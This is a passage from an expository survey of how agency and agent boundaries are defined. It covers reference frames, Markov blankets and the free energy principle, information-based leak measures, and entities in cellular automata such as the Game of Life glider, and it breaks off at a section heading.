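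It is also unclear how far back a creation process goes. A person can't learn a different knee-jerk reflex if the current one starts to have bad effects. But people might have evolved a different reflex in a different world, so the reflex together with millions of years of evolution would pass the test.

The useful boundary again depends on the question. A householder who wants to know what will happen after a new machine is installed should consider the thermostat alone, since its designers won't be there to correct it. Someone who wants to know why the thermostat switches on at low temperatures rather than high ones has to consider the designers too.

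### Four choices behind a judgement of agency

Abel and colleagues argue that these difficulties are general, and that any judgement about whether something has agency depends on a reference frame. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but count having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it as two separate conditions. A reference frame makes a choice about each of the resulting four, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about a thermostat:

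| What the frame has to settle | A choice that favours agency | A choice that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary | The thermostat and its designers | The thermostat alone |
| What causes the action | A model that includes the designers' choices | A model that includes only the switch and the temperature |
| What counts as a goal | Any result that the behaviour tends to produce | Only a goal that explains more than the mechanism does |
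| What counts as adapting | Any change in output when the input changes | Only a change in the rule that links them |

Franklin and Graesser wrote in 1997 that agency has to be defined with respect to an environment, as *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) notes. Abel and colleagues go further by making all four conditions relative. Their case that the boundary is relative rests partly on Jiang's results about reinforcement learning. For the cause of an action, they use the finding that Kenton's labels depend on the choice of variables.

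They argue that we can find a goal for anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. To exclude such cases, we need a further principle about which goals are meaningful, such as Dennett's criterion that the goal should help us understand the system.

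*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) supports this point with a proof. It describes a system only by its inputs and outputs, and connects it to an imagined environment with a condition for success. If the system's outputs involve no randomness, its behaviour is the single best policy for some environment and success condition. This applies to a broken thermostat as well as a working one. The behaviour of a system that chooses at random between two outputs can't be the single best policy, because always choosing one of them would work at least as well.

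Random behaviour can be the best policy for a system with limited abilities. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never turns off, he misses his exit. His best policy is to decide at random at each exit. Whether someone's behaviour is the best way to reach a goal therefore also depends on which alternatives we think they had.

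McGregor and colleagues doubt that we can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle by asking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some task. But they also find that an interpretation has to develop consistently. If a policy is optimal for some environment now, it will still be optimal at the next step for that environment, updated to reflect what has just happened. An observer can choose how to interpret the thermostat at the start, but can't freely change the interpretation from one minute to the next.

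An earlier proposal, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), makes the interpretation part of the definition. It pairs a physical system with a decision problem in which some facts are hidden, and proposes to call the pair an agent if the system's physical states could represent beliefs about those facts and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. Someone has to choose the problem, but whether the system then meets these conditions is a matter of fact.

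### Are these choices arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a reference frame "arbitrary", but frames are much less arbitrary in physics, where the term comes from. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30. Her speed is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform, and anyone can convert one speed into the other by adding or subtracting the train's speed. Some facts are also invariant, meaning the same in every frame, such as whether she bumps into the drinks trolley.

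Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical so far, and leave a mathematical definition of frames, a formal proof and the choice between frames to later work. They also don't provide a rule for converting judgements of agency between frames, or a list of facts that all frames share.

Without such rules, some of Abel and colleagues' examples may not be about frames in the physicist's sense. A thermostat alone and a thermostat with its designers are different things, so it isn't surprising that only one is an agent. Similarly, a suitcase weighs more with clothes in it, but that doesn't make its weight relative to a frame. They anticipate this objection to the boundary condition and answer that their argument also rests on the other three conditions.

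The condition about causes gives Kenton and colleagues less support than they suggest for their claim that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent where another rules it out. All three of the thermometer models contain an agent. A model that recorded only whether the mouse gets the cheese would contain none, but it couldn't rule out an agent because it would leave out the mouse's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues do say that the level of detail in a model may affect whether the procedure finds agents, so there may be better examples of their claim.

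Whether something has a goal or adapts depends on what we mean by those words. But people who disagree about who counts as tall can still agree about everyone's height. Similarly, everyone can agree that the thermostat keeps to its old rule after someone replaces the heater with a cooler, and may disagree only about whether to call it adaptive. What a system does in such experiments is therefore a good candidate for something that all frames share, like the average reward that doesn't change in Jiang's analysis.

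"Arbitrary" might mean only that nothing in the system forces us to choose one frame. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject even this claim about the boundary of a living thing, since they think a bacterium marks itself off from its surroundings. "Arbitrary" might instead mean that every frame is as good as any other. Abel and colleagues don't show this, and they suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, which would make some better than others.

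A frame can even be wrong. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), an independent paper based on a very small simulated world, measures a system's control by how far its actions can affect what happens outside it. In one test, an external schedule drives the system. The system has no control when we model the schedule correctly, but if we mistake the schedule for the system's own choice, it seems to have one bit of control, enough to select between two outcomes.

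### Translating between descriptions

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond have since worked out rules for translating between some descriptions of agents. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask when a detailed model of several agents agrees with a simpler model that treats them as one. Their condition is roughly:

P(τ(V) | change y in the detailed model) = P(V\* | change ω(y) in the simple model)

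V stands for the variables of the detailed model, and V\* for those of the simple one. The rule τ translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, and ω does the same for changes an experimenter makes to the mechanisms. If the equation holds, making a change in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the change first and making it in the simple model.

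Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a learning program made of two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the program as a whole seems to. Kenton and colleagues had offered two models of this program, one with two agents and one with a single agent that maximises reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a one-step version of the program, the single-agent model is a correct translation of the two-agent model.

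Some ways of drawing the boundary misdescribe this program. If we treat only the critic as an agent and the actor as part of its environment, the standard analysis of incentives implies that the program isn't trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this a modelling mistake that could lead developers to underestimate what the program will do.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a limited kind of invariance. If none of the mechanisms behind a variable in the detailed model ever responds to changes elsewhere, the corresponding variable in the simple model can't be a "non-trivial agent", meaning one whose policy differs between some situations. The proof assumes that the translation meets certain conditions, including that it loses no information about the variable's inputs. Under these conditions, describing the unadaptable parts of a thermostat more broadly can't turn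 them into such an agent. Adding the designers brings in mechanisms that do respond, so the result no longer applies.

The requirement that the policy can change excludes rocks and broken thermostats, but it doesn't exclude empty goals, which rate every outcome equally. An empty goal would also fit the changing policy of a thermostat whose rule drifted as it rusted.

In a simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues tested how well the behaviour of a group matches that of a single agent. A thousand citizens of five countries voted on how much their own country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new levels of pollution by treating each country as one agent with a goal of its own. They compared the errors with those from a baseline that assumed pollution would stay the same:

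| How each country votes | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, in which people pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent worked very well under the first two systems and was worse than useless under the third. The simulation is deliberately simple, and the researchers assumed what kind of goal a country would have. The poor result for random choice might be partly because the model was hard to fit. Still, the simulation shows that we can test whether a boundary around a group is useful, instead of just choosing one.

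In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) reject this approach. They count Kenton's account among those that depend on an outside observer, and object that such accounts can change with the observer's assumptions and that predicting behaviour does not explain what causes it. They propose a theory of how a system starts its own actions, in which a higher level of the system, such as its beliefs and desires, follows its own laws and controls the physical level through feedback.

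The objection is a fair criticism of the intentional stance, which makes no claim about mechanisms, but less so of the test by Kenton and colleagues, which depends on changing mechanisms and seeing what responds. Ohmura and colleagues also don't try to explain how a system determines its own boundary. They say we must distinguish a system from its environment before we can explain how an action starts inside it.

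## A moving body and the Markov blanket

One way to tell a system from its environment is statistical. Most of what passes between a person's body and the world goes through the body's surface, which includes the eyes and the linings of the lungs and gut. Someone who knew the full state of that surface might learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. A set of variables that separates two other sets in this way is called a Markov blanket, and some researchers hope it marks where an agent ends. The idea works less well for things that move, as most agents do.

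### How a blanket separates inside from outside

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about probabilities. If I stands for the variables inside, O for those outside and B for the blanket, the definition is:

p(I, O | B) = p(I | B) × p(O | B)

Once we know B, learning about the outside doesn't change what we should expect of the inside, or the other way round. The term "Markov blanket" usually refers to the smallest set with this property.

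An invented example applies the definition to the walker with the stick. The walker's brain sends a signal, which is 0 or 1 equally often. It passes from the brain to the hand, from the hand to the stick and from the stick to a wall. Each link copies the signal correctly with probability 0.9. The table shows how likely it is that a 1 reaches the wall, depending on what we already know:

| What we know | Chance of a 1 at the wall |
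|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Brain is 1 | 0.756 |
| Hand is 1 | 0.82 |
| Hand is 1, brain is 1 | 0.82 |
| Hand is 1, brain is 0 | 0.82 |
| Stick is 1 | 0.9 |
| Stick is 1, hand and brain are 0 | 0.9 |

The brain's signal helps us predict what happens at the wall, unless we already know the hand's signal. The hand is therefore a blanket with the brain inside it and the stick and wall outside, which puts the agent's boundary at the palm. The stick is also a blanket, with the brain and hand inside it and only the wall outside, which puts the boundary at the stick's tip. Both boundaries pass the test perfectly, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

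The test does rule out some boundaries. If the walker could also kick the wall, the brain would affect the wall through the foot as well as the hand. Knowing the hand's signal would no longer be enough, so the blanket would have to include the foot.

In a network of causes, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues illustrate this in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) with an example adapted from Pearl. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can trigger a motion-sensitive alarm by moving, and a power surge can also trigger it. The blanket around "something moved" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. The surge is included because, once we know that the alarm went off, learning of a surge makes it less likely that anything moved.

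### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to a theory of living things. His free energy principle holds that any system that organises itself and stays distinct from its surroundings must behave as if it were minimising a quantity called free energy:

F = D − ln p(y)

Here y is what the system observes. D measures how far the system's current guess about the hidden causes of y is from the best possible guess. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The other term, −ln p(y), is larger for more surprising observations.

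For example, we can knock on a watermelon to guess whether it is ripe. Suppose that half of all watermelons are ripe, and that 80% of ripe ones sound dull but 20% of unripe ones do too. After a dull sound, the best guess is that the melon is ripe with probability 0.8. For someone who makes that guess, D is zero and F is 0.69. For someone who still thinks the chances are even, F is 0.92. A system can lower F by improving its guess, as in this example. It can also act to make its observations less surprising, as when someone who is unusually cold puts on a coat.

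The principle needs a boundary, because there has to be a system that does the guessing and a world for it to guess about. Friston uses a Markov blanket, which he divides into two parts:

| Kind of variable | Example in a person | What it does not directly affect |
|---|---|---|
| External | The weather | Active and internal variables |
| Sensory | The retina | – |
| Active | The muscles | – |
| Internal | The brain | Sensory and external variables |

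The outside therefore influences the inside only through the blanket. Supporters of the principle infer that we can treat the internal variables as the system's guess about what is outside. Some conclude that anything with a Markov blanket is at least a rudimentary agent.

But the arrangement in the table is symmetrical. It stays the same if we swap "internal" with "external" and "sensory" with "active", though the swap makes the weather the agent and the person its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to be the active source of its interactions with its surroundings. We can't use a Markov blanket to identify that source, because its definition applies to both sides in the same way.

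In 2013 Friston ran a simulation to show how blankets could form at the origin of life. Particles that affected one another only at short range drifted through a thick fluid until they settled into a blob. Friston recorded which particles influenced which, and used a standard method to pick out the eight most densely connected. He labelled these eight "internal" and traced their direct causes, their direct effects and the other causes of those effects. The particles he found this way formed the blanket, and they surrounded the eight like a cell membrane.

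### Features of a model or edges in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues think this work confuses two kinds of Markov blanket. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a scientist's model, and it shows which variables the scientist can ignore when estimating another variable. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane. Inferring a Friston blanket from a Pearl blanket requires assumptions that the mathematics doesn't provide.

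Friston's simulation relies on several modelling choices. As Bruineberg and colleagues point out, he fixed the number of internal particles in advance, and he counted electrochemical influences but ignored the mechanical forces between the same particles. He also assumed that the system had reached a steady state when he stopped it. The ring around the eight particles isn't surprising, since in a crowded fluid the particles close enough to affect a group at short range are the ones surrounding it.

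The simulation also shows that a Markov blanket doesn't determine what is inside it. Friston had to choose the internal particles before he could identify their blanket, and a different choice would have produced a different blanket.

Bruineberg and colleagues develop the objection with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor decides to tap a patient's knee, and the hammer triggers neurones in the spinal cord, which make the leg kick. The patient's brain can trigger the same neurones if the patient decides to move. Someone else could also move the leg by kicking it. The blanket depends on which variable we treat as internal:

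| Internal variable | Its blanket |
|---|---|
| The brain's command to the leg | The patient's intention, the spinal neurones, the hammer |
| The spinal neurones | The brain's command, the hammer, the leg's movement, the other person's kick |

In both cases the doctor's hammer is part of the patient's blanket, although nobody would call it part of the patient's surface. Like the power surge in the alarm example, it is included because it is another cause of the same effect. If we take the spinal neurones as internal and apply the free energy principle literally, the neurones seem to be inferring the doctor's intentions from the hammer, a conclusion Bruineberg and colleagues find wildly implausible.

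A more detailed model might help. The hammer stretches a tendon, which sends a signal to the neurones. If we add the tendon to the model, it takes the hammer's place in the blanket. But we can always add more detail. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Michael Anderson's worry that the last cause before the brain might turn out to be the chemicals at the nearest synapse. The blanket would then be well inside the skull, and the eyes and hands would be part of the environment.

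The reflex example is a strong objection to inferring an agent's boundary directly from a diagram, but a weaker argument that Markov blankets are only features of models. Although scientists choose which variables to include, an experiment can then show whether the hammer affects the neurones directly or only through the tendon. Kenton and colleagues' tests for finding agents also depend on which variables are chosen, but experiments can then determine the result.

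### Whether a theory should give one boundary

The paper by Bruineberg and colleagues appeared with 35 commentaries. One replies that we should never have expected a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary. It adds that the extra assumptions needed to pick a boundary are not arbitrary and don't reduce Markov blankets to mere tools.

This is a good answer to the complaint that there are too many blankets. The palm and the tip of the stick are both reasonable places for the walker to end, so a theory that allowed only one would be incomplete. But supporters of the free energy principle had also promised to settle old disputes, including whether a mind can extend into a notebook. If several blankets are legitimate, a blanket around Otto and his notebook doesn't show that the notebook is part of his mind.

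Another reply is that the two kinds of blanket are the ends of a scale. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, suggest starting with a blanket as a convenient tool and then adding what is known about a particular system, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. As the model becomes more specific about causes, its blanket becomes a better candidate for a real boundary. They think the blanket is still useful because it specifies which part of the model concerns the boundary.

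This seems right as a description of good scientific practice, but anyone who accepts it also accepts much of the original criticism. If we are confident that the membrane is the cell's edge because we know how it forms, then the statistics alone were not enough to identify the edge.

Seth and colleagues draw a similar distinction between being a model of the environment and having one. A centrifugal governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine with spinning weights, responds so reliably to the engine that an observer can treat it as a model of the engine. A brain that predicts its own sensory signals has a model and can use it, perhaps to imagine things that aren't there. They think we are justified in saying that a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. By that test, the governor would not have a model, although it has a Markov blanket.

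Yon and Corlett (2022) instead propose that people and animals may themselves represent the boundary between their bodies and the world as something like a Markov blanket. If so, blankets would be part of an agent's psychology. They might help explain why a rubber hand can feel like part of the body, and they would be evidence of where the agent takes itself to end.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) respond to the commentaries in *The Emperor Is Naked*. They return to what Friston blankets can explain and close by criticising the indiscriminate use of both blankets and the free energy principle.

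### Memory and the history of a boundary

A more technical objection is that living things may rarely have exact blankets. Aguilera and Buckley (2022) argue that the idea comes from networks without loops or time, whereas organisms and their surroundings constantly affect each other. These interactions create links between inside and outside that make exact blankets "highly unusual".

Memory can prevent the surface of the body from being a Markov blanket. Suppose a man sees lightning split a tree and then shuts his eyes. His eyes no longer carry any trace of the tree, but his memory still matches the damage. Even if we already know the present state of his senses and muscles, looking at the tree can tell us more about what is in his head, so the surface of his body is not a blanket at that moment.

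A person's skin could still be a Markov blanket over a longer period. If we knew everything that had ever passed through their senses and muscles, we would learn nothing more about their memory from a tree they once saw. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, define blankets over whole histories instead of single moments. They acknowledge that even when a system's inside and outside never interact directly, its long-run statistics will not usually have a blanket. Using histories solves the problem in theory, but nobody could record the whole history of a person's skin.

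### An agent that goes where it likes

Each of these blankets is a set of variables fixed in advance. The researcher Sam Eisenstat argued that this makes them unsuitable for agents that move. Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant, published the argument.

Suppose we model the world as physics might, with a variable for the contents of each place at each moment. A Markov blanket in this model encloses a fixed set of places and times. We can draw one around a rock that stays still, or around a train that keeps to its timetable. But suppose a dog is standing between two squares. If it hears a whistle it runs to the left square, and otherwise it runs to the right one. We now have to choose which squares to put inside the blanket at the next moment:

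| Squares inside the blanket | If the dog runs left | If the dog runs right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Dog inside | Only air inside, dog outside |
| Right | Only air inside, dog outside | Dog inside |
| Both | Dog and air inside | Dog and air inside |
| Neither | Dog outside | Dog outside |

No choice puts only the dog inside the blanket in both cases. Almost everything we would call an agent moves in response to what it senses, so the problem is very general.

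Waiting to see where the dog goes doesn't help, because whether a set of squares is a blanket depends on the model's probabilities before we learn what happened. If we already knew the contents of every square, knowing some squares would give us no new information about others, and every set of squares would trivially count as a blanket.

We could instead build a model with a variable that represents the dog wherever it is. A blanket around that variable would move with the dog. But to build this model, we must already have separated the dog from its surroundings, so we don't need a blanket to find it.

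### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that Demski's definition was too narrow because it assumed that a blanket must be a set of the model's original variables that cuts the network in two. A blanket can also include any quantity calculated from those variables, such as the temperature of the dog's skin. The squares that determine this temperature change as the dog moves, but it always has a value.

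Wentworth then raised an objection to his own reply. To say which quantity is the blanket, we seem to need to know where the agent will be, and so to have already found the agent. He thought the objection was basically right, but took it to show that the simplest version of the idea is missing something about the agent's location, not that agents lack Markov blankets.

Demski disagreed with that objection, although it supported his side. He argued that someone can know that the temperature of the dog's skin and the light falling on it form part of a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He added a note to his original argument saying that it had unnecessarily assumed a blanket must fit neatly into the model's network of causes, so he withdrew the claim that a moving agent can't have a Markov blanket.

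If a blanket is a set of variables in a causal network, we can see which variables carry influence into the agent and which carry it out, and so distinguish what the agent senses from what it does. An arbitrary quantity calculated from many variables has no obvious place in the network, and Demski thought it would be hard to distinguish inputs from outputs using such quantities alone.

One suggestion in the discussion was to build a simpler causal model with a variable for the dog and translate between the two models, much as Jørgensen and colleagues later did for groups. This would restore the distinction between inputs and outputs, but we would still have to find the simpler model.

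### Measuring leaks

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, approaches the problem differently. He doesn't require a boundary to be perfect, and measures how much information gets past it. He divides the world at each moment t into four parts: the inside V, an active boundary A, a passive boundary P and the environment E. These can be any functions of the state of the world, so the boundary can follow an agent as it moves. He then defines two kinds of leak:

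Infiltration: I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration: I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one thing from another, given what comes after the vertical line. Infiltration measures how much the environment helps us predict the agent's next inner state and actions when we already know the agent and its boundary. Exfiltration measures how much the agent's inner state helps us predict what happens around it when we already know everything else. Critch combines each measure over time, and the boundary is perfect if both results are zero.

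For example, a scanner outside someone's head might pick up signals from the brain that the person's actions don't reveal. Suppose it reads one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the reading is always right, the boundary leaks 1 bit. If it is right 90% of the time, the boundary leaks 0.53 bits, and at 60% it leaks only 0.03 bits. A reading that is right half the time is no better than guessing, so nothing leaks.

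This suits real bodies better than an exact blanket does, since a body that leaks a little heat or magnetism still has a boundary. It also keeps the distinction between inputs and outputs. But the measure can only evaluate a proposed boundary, and a small leak doesn't make that boundary the right one. In the chain from the brain to the wall, the boundaries at the palm and at the stick's tip both leak nothing.

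### Labels that change over time

Beck and Ramstead try to find moving boundaries automatically. They agree with critics of the free energy principle on the important point that every particle has a Markov blanket at every moment, so having one can't be what makes something an object. Some supporters of the principle had also required an object and its blanket to always consist of the same matter. Beck and Ramstead reject this requirement because it excludes flames, which constantly burn new fuel, but includes any piece of an unlit fuse.

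Beck and Ramstead add a different requirement, simplicity. The best way to divide a system into objects is the one that gives the simplest accurate description of how the whole system behaves. A proton, for example, is made of many smaller particles, but we can predict what it will do from a few properties such as its mass and charge. They admit that this requirement comes from outside the free energy principle.

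Their algorithm receives measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point on a fuse. In the simplest case, with one object, it works as follows:

1. Give each element a label at each moment: inside, boundary or environment. An element can't change directly from environment to inside, or back, without being boundary in between.
2. Summarise the behaviour of all the elements with the same label in a few numbers. The numbers for the inside and the environment may affect each other only through those for the boundary.
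3. Revise the labels to fit the summaries better, then revise the summaries to fit the labels, and repeat until neither changes much.
4. Adjust the rules for how the summaries and labels change over time, and go back to the labels.

The method automatically penalises complicated descriptions. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each set of data and kept the best-scoring result. The labels are variables in the model, with probabilities that depend on the data, so the algorithm avoids Eisenstat's problem: it doesn't have to fix in advance which places the object will occupy.

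They tried it on four simulated systems:

| System | What the algorithm labelled as the object | What it labelled as the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that pass on a swing | The moving balls | Balls that are briefly moving fast because of a collision |
| A burning fuse | The flame | The front and back of the burning zone |
| The Lorenz attractor, a point that moves chaotically around two loops | The point when it is near one loop | The point when it is crossing between loops |
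| Particles that form a cell-like shape | Five objects, including versions of a membrane and a nucleus | – |

The fuse simulation is the best evidence for the method. Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames that moved along a fuse at different speeds, some steadily and some irregularly. The flame's label moved with the flame, although the burning material changed constantly, and when one flame went out, the object disappeared. This result is a good answer to critics who had used flames as an example of things Markov blankets can't describe. The algorithm sometimes labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead, but those results scored worse.

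Newton's cradle had two common solutions. In the one shown in the table, the stationary balls are the environment. In the other, they are the boundary between the moving balls on one side, which are the object, and those on the other side, which are the environment. Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the cradle in both ways, as a single pendulum or as two groups of balls that affect each other. An earlier method that looked for a fixed blanket based on forces always picked an object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new method gives more sensible results, but favouring simpler solutions still leaves more than one.

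The other two systems show that the algorithm's "objects" need not be things in the ordinary sense. The Lorenz attractor has only one moving point, which the algorithm labels "object" on one side of the attractor and "environment" on the other, so the labels mark two phases of its motion. In the cell simulation, Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects and the algorithm used five: the disordered soup at the start, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus. Most people would say the cell had one membrane and one nucleus, each of which changed. Eight particles between the membrane and the nucleus also kept switching labels as the cell pulsed.

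None of the four systems is an agent in the sense of pursuing goals, so the tests don't show that the algorithm could find the boundary of a dog. The algorithm also can't reliably predict where a boundary will move next. The version Beck and Ramstead tested assumes that the summaries change linearly and that the labels change independently of them, so without new data it soon loses track of which element has which label. They plan to remove these simplifications. They also say that a good label is useful for prediction and need not have any deeper significance, which is close to what Bruineberg and colleagues said about Pearl blankets.

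A model of the walker needs a rule for when the stick joins the agent and when it leaves, and labels that change over time could supply one. The stick swings with the hand while the walker holds it and lies still afterwards, so the simplest description would probably group it with the body only while it is in use. But a rucksack also moves with the walker, so an algorithm that looks for simple descriptions of movement might put both inside the agent, although the walker feels the ground through the stick and not through the rucksack.

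## An agent inside a cellular automaton, and whose preferences count

The boundary of a moving thing is easier to study in a world simple enough to draw on squared paper. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, by the same rule. The best known is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) gives the rules:

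- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- Any other live cell dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life.

A pattern of five live cells called the glider travels across the grid. The table follows it for four steps, with live cells in black:

| Row | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
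| 2 | □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| 3 | ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
| 4 | □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

At every step, two of the glider's five live cells die and two dead cells come to life. After four steps the glider returns to its original shape, one square down and one to the right. After eight steps, all five cells that were live at the start are dead.

*Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature* (2026) compares the glider's motion to the behaviour of a small life form. But the rules refer only to a cell and its neighbours, so someone could calculate every later grid without noticing that anything had moved. A formal theory of agents would have to identify the glider without anyone pointing it out, and then determine whether it is an agent.

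Some work on agents in such worlds avoids the first task by starting with an agent already marked off from the rest of the grid. For example, *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes an agent as an automaton simulated inside a world like the Game of Life. It proves that the automaton's edge is a boundary in Jiang's sense if the edge coincides with the automaton's inputs and outputs.

### Patterns whose parts support one another

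Biehl looks for patterns whose parts make one another more probable, and these patterns don't have to be marked off in advance. He argues that a definition of such entities must not rule out anything that known agents do, so it must allow an entity to cover several cells and steps, to move between cells, and to be different or absent if the world starts differently. A fixed set of cells can't do all of this, for the same reason that no fixed set of squares could follow Eisenstat's dog. Biehl therefore defines an entity within a single history of the world, as a list of cells at particular steps together with their contents.

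To test a pattern, he splits it into parts and calculates:

integration = log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ]

If the parts are unrelated, the probability of the whole equals the product of the parts' probabilities, and the result is 0. A positive result means that the parts occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Biehl repeats this for every way of splitting the pattern and calls the lowest result complete local integration. The pattern is an entity if that result is positive. The Game of Life is deterministic, so its probabilities have to come from picking the starting grid at random.

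One of Biehl's test worlds has just two cells, which never change and don't affect each other. Suppose each starts black or white with equal probability, both turn out black, and we watch them for three steps:

| Pattern | Probability of the whole | Split with the lowest result | Product of the parts | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cell black at steps 1, 2 and 3 | 1/2 | Step 1 from steps 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 1 bit |
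| First cell black at steps 1 and 3 | 1/2 | Step 1 from step 3 | 1/4 | 1 bit |
| Both cells black at steps 1, 2 and 3 | 1/4 | First cell from second cell | 1/4 | 0 bits |

Under this definition, the two cells sensibly don't count as a single entity. But a pattern that skips step 2 qualifies as an entity as easily as one that includes it. Each cell contains four overlapping entities (steps 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3, and all three), where most people would count one.

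Applying the test to a real glider is much harder. Four steps of a glider contain 20 live cells, which can be split into groups in more than 50 trillion ways. Biehl accepts that the calculation is feasible for large systems only with considerable approximation.

### Action and perception without goals

Each of Biehl's entities is a complete history, so it can't choose between futures. He defines action by comparing an entity with entities in other possible histories. An entity acts at a given moment if a different entity could have existed in exactly the same surroundings and done something else next, so an observer couldn't have predicted the action from the surroundings alone. An entity may act by changing the contents of its cells or which cells it occupies.

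This captures the idea that the action comes from the entity rather than its surroundings, but it includes too much. A Parkinson's tremor would usually count, because the patient's surroundings don't determine when the hand will shake. Barandiaran and colleagues excluded the tremor because it lacks a norm.

Biehl defines an entity's perceptions by how its surroundings affect what it does next. He takes all entities with the same past and groups their possible surroundings by how the entities are likely to act. If a dog would run left after either a whistle or a shout, and right otherwise, the whistle and the shout are the same perception.

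Two overlapping entities can share a past and both exist in the same history, like the patterns that cover steps 1 to 2 and steps 1 to 3 in the example. The probabilities of their futures may then not add up to 1, so the theorist has to leave some entities out. In one of Biehl's test worlds, two ways of doing this gave slightly different perceptions.

Biehl's thesis doesn't define goals, and *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017), which applies the same approach to gliders, also leaves goals to future work. A glider would be an unlikely candidate to have them anyway, since it keeps moving in the same direction until it hits something. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) used machine learning to find automata with more capable patterns, which move around obstacles and keep their bodies intact.

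### Individuals by degrees

Biehl's test sorts patterns into entities and everything else. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues instead treat individuality as a matter of degree and allow individuals to contain other individuals. Some kinds of cell act more independently than others, for example, and cells contain organelles. They want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find living things without knowing what to expect. It should also work for ant colonies, whose members don't touch, and for viruses, which need a host cell's machinery to reproduce.

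Their central idea is that an individual carries information from its own past into its future, while an arbitrary collection of things does not. One way to measure this is:

I(Sₜ₊₁ ; Sₜ | Eₜ)

S is the candidate individual, E is its environment, and I is mutual information, as in Critch's measure of leaks. Suppose a cell is equally likely to be black or white, whatever its environment is like. If it always keeps its colour, it scores 1 bit, and if it sometimes changes at random, it scores less. If it copies its environment, it scores 0, because we can already predict its colour from the environment. The cell that never changes gets the highest score although it does nothing, so a high score isn't enough to make something an agent.

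Gliders are a problem for this approach too. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) provisionally reads the candidates that Krakauer and colleagues compare from one step to the next as fixed sets of variables. A glider soon leaves any fixed set of cells.

Doubrovinski's own approach is to change a region and see where the change can be recovered later. This distinguishes two exact copies of a pattern, since changing one need not affect the other. He applies it to an automaton in which a cell is live at the next step if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are live now. Under this rule, a pattern four cells wide becomes four exact copies of itself after four steps. The copies no longer affect one another, so he counts them as four individuals.

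A region made from half of one copy and half of another also contains everything needed to reconstruct the original. It is the right size and easy to specify, so only the requirement that a region be connected rules it out. Doubrovinski also proves that nothing in this automaton makes one region a more natural individual than any other of the same shape, because the rule copies every pattern alike. He thinks a world with preferred individuals would need something like a membrane that repairs itself. Barandiaran and colleagues began with a similar example, a bacterium.

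### Preferences from a pattern of cells

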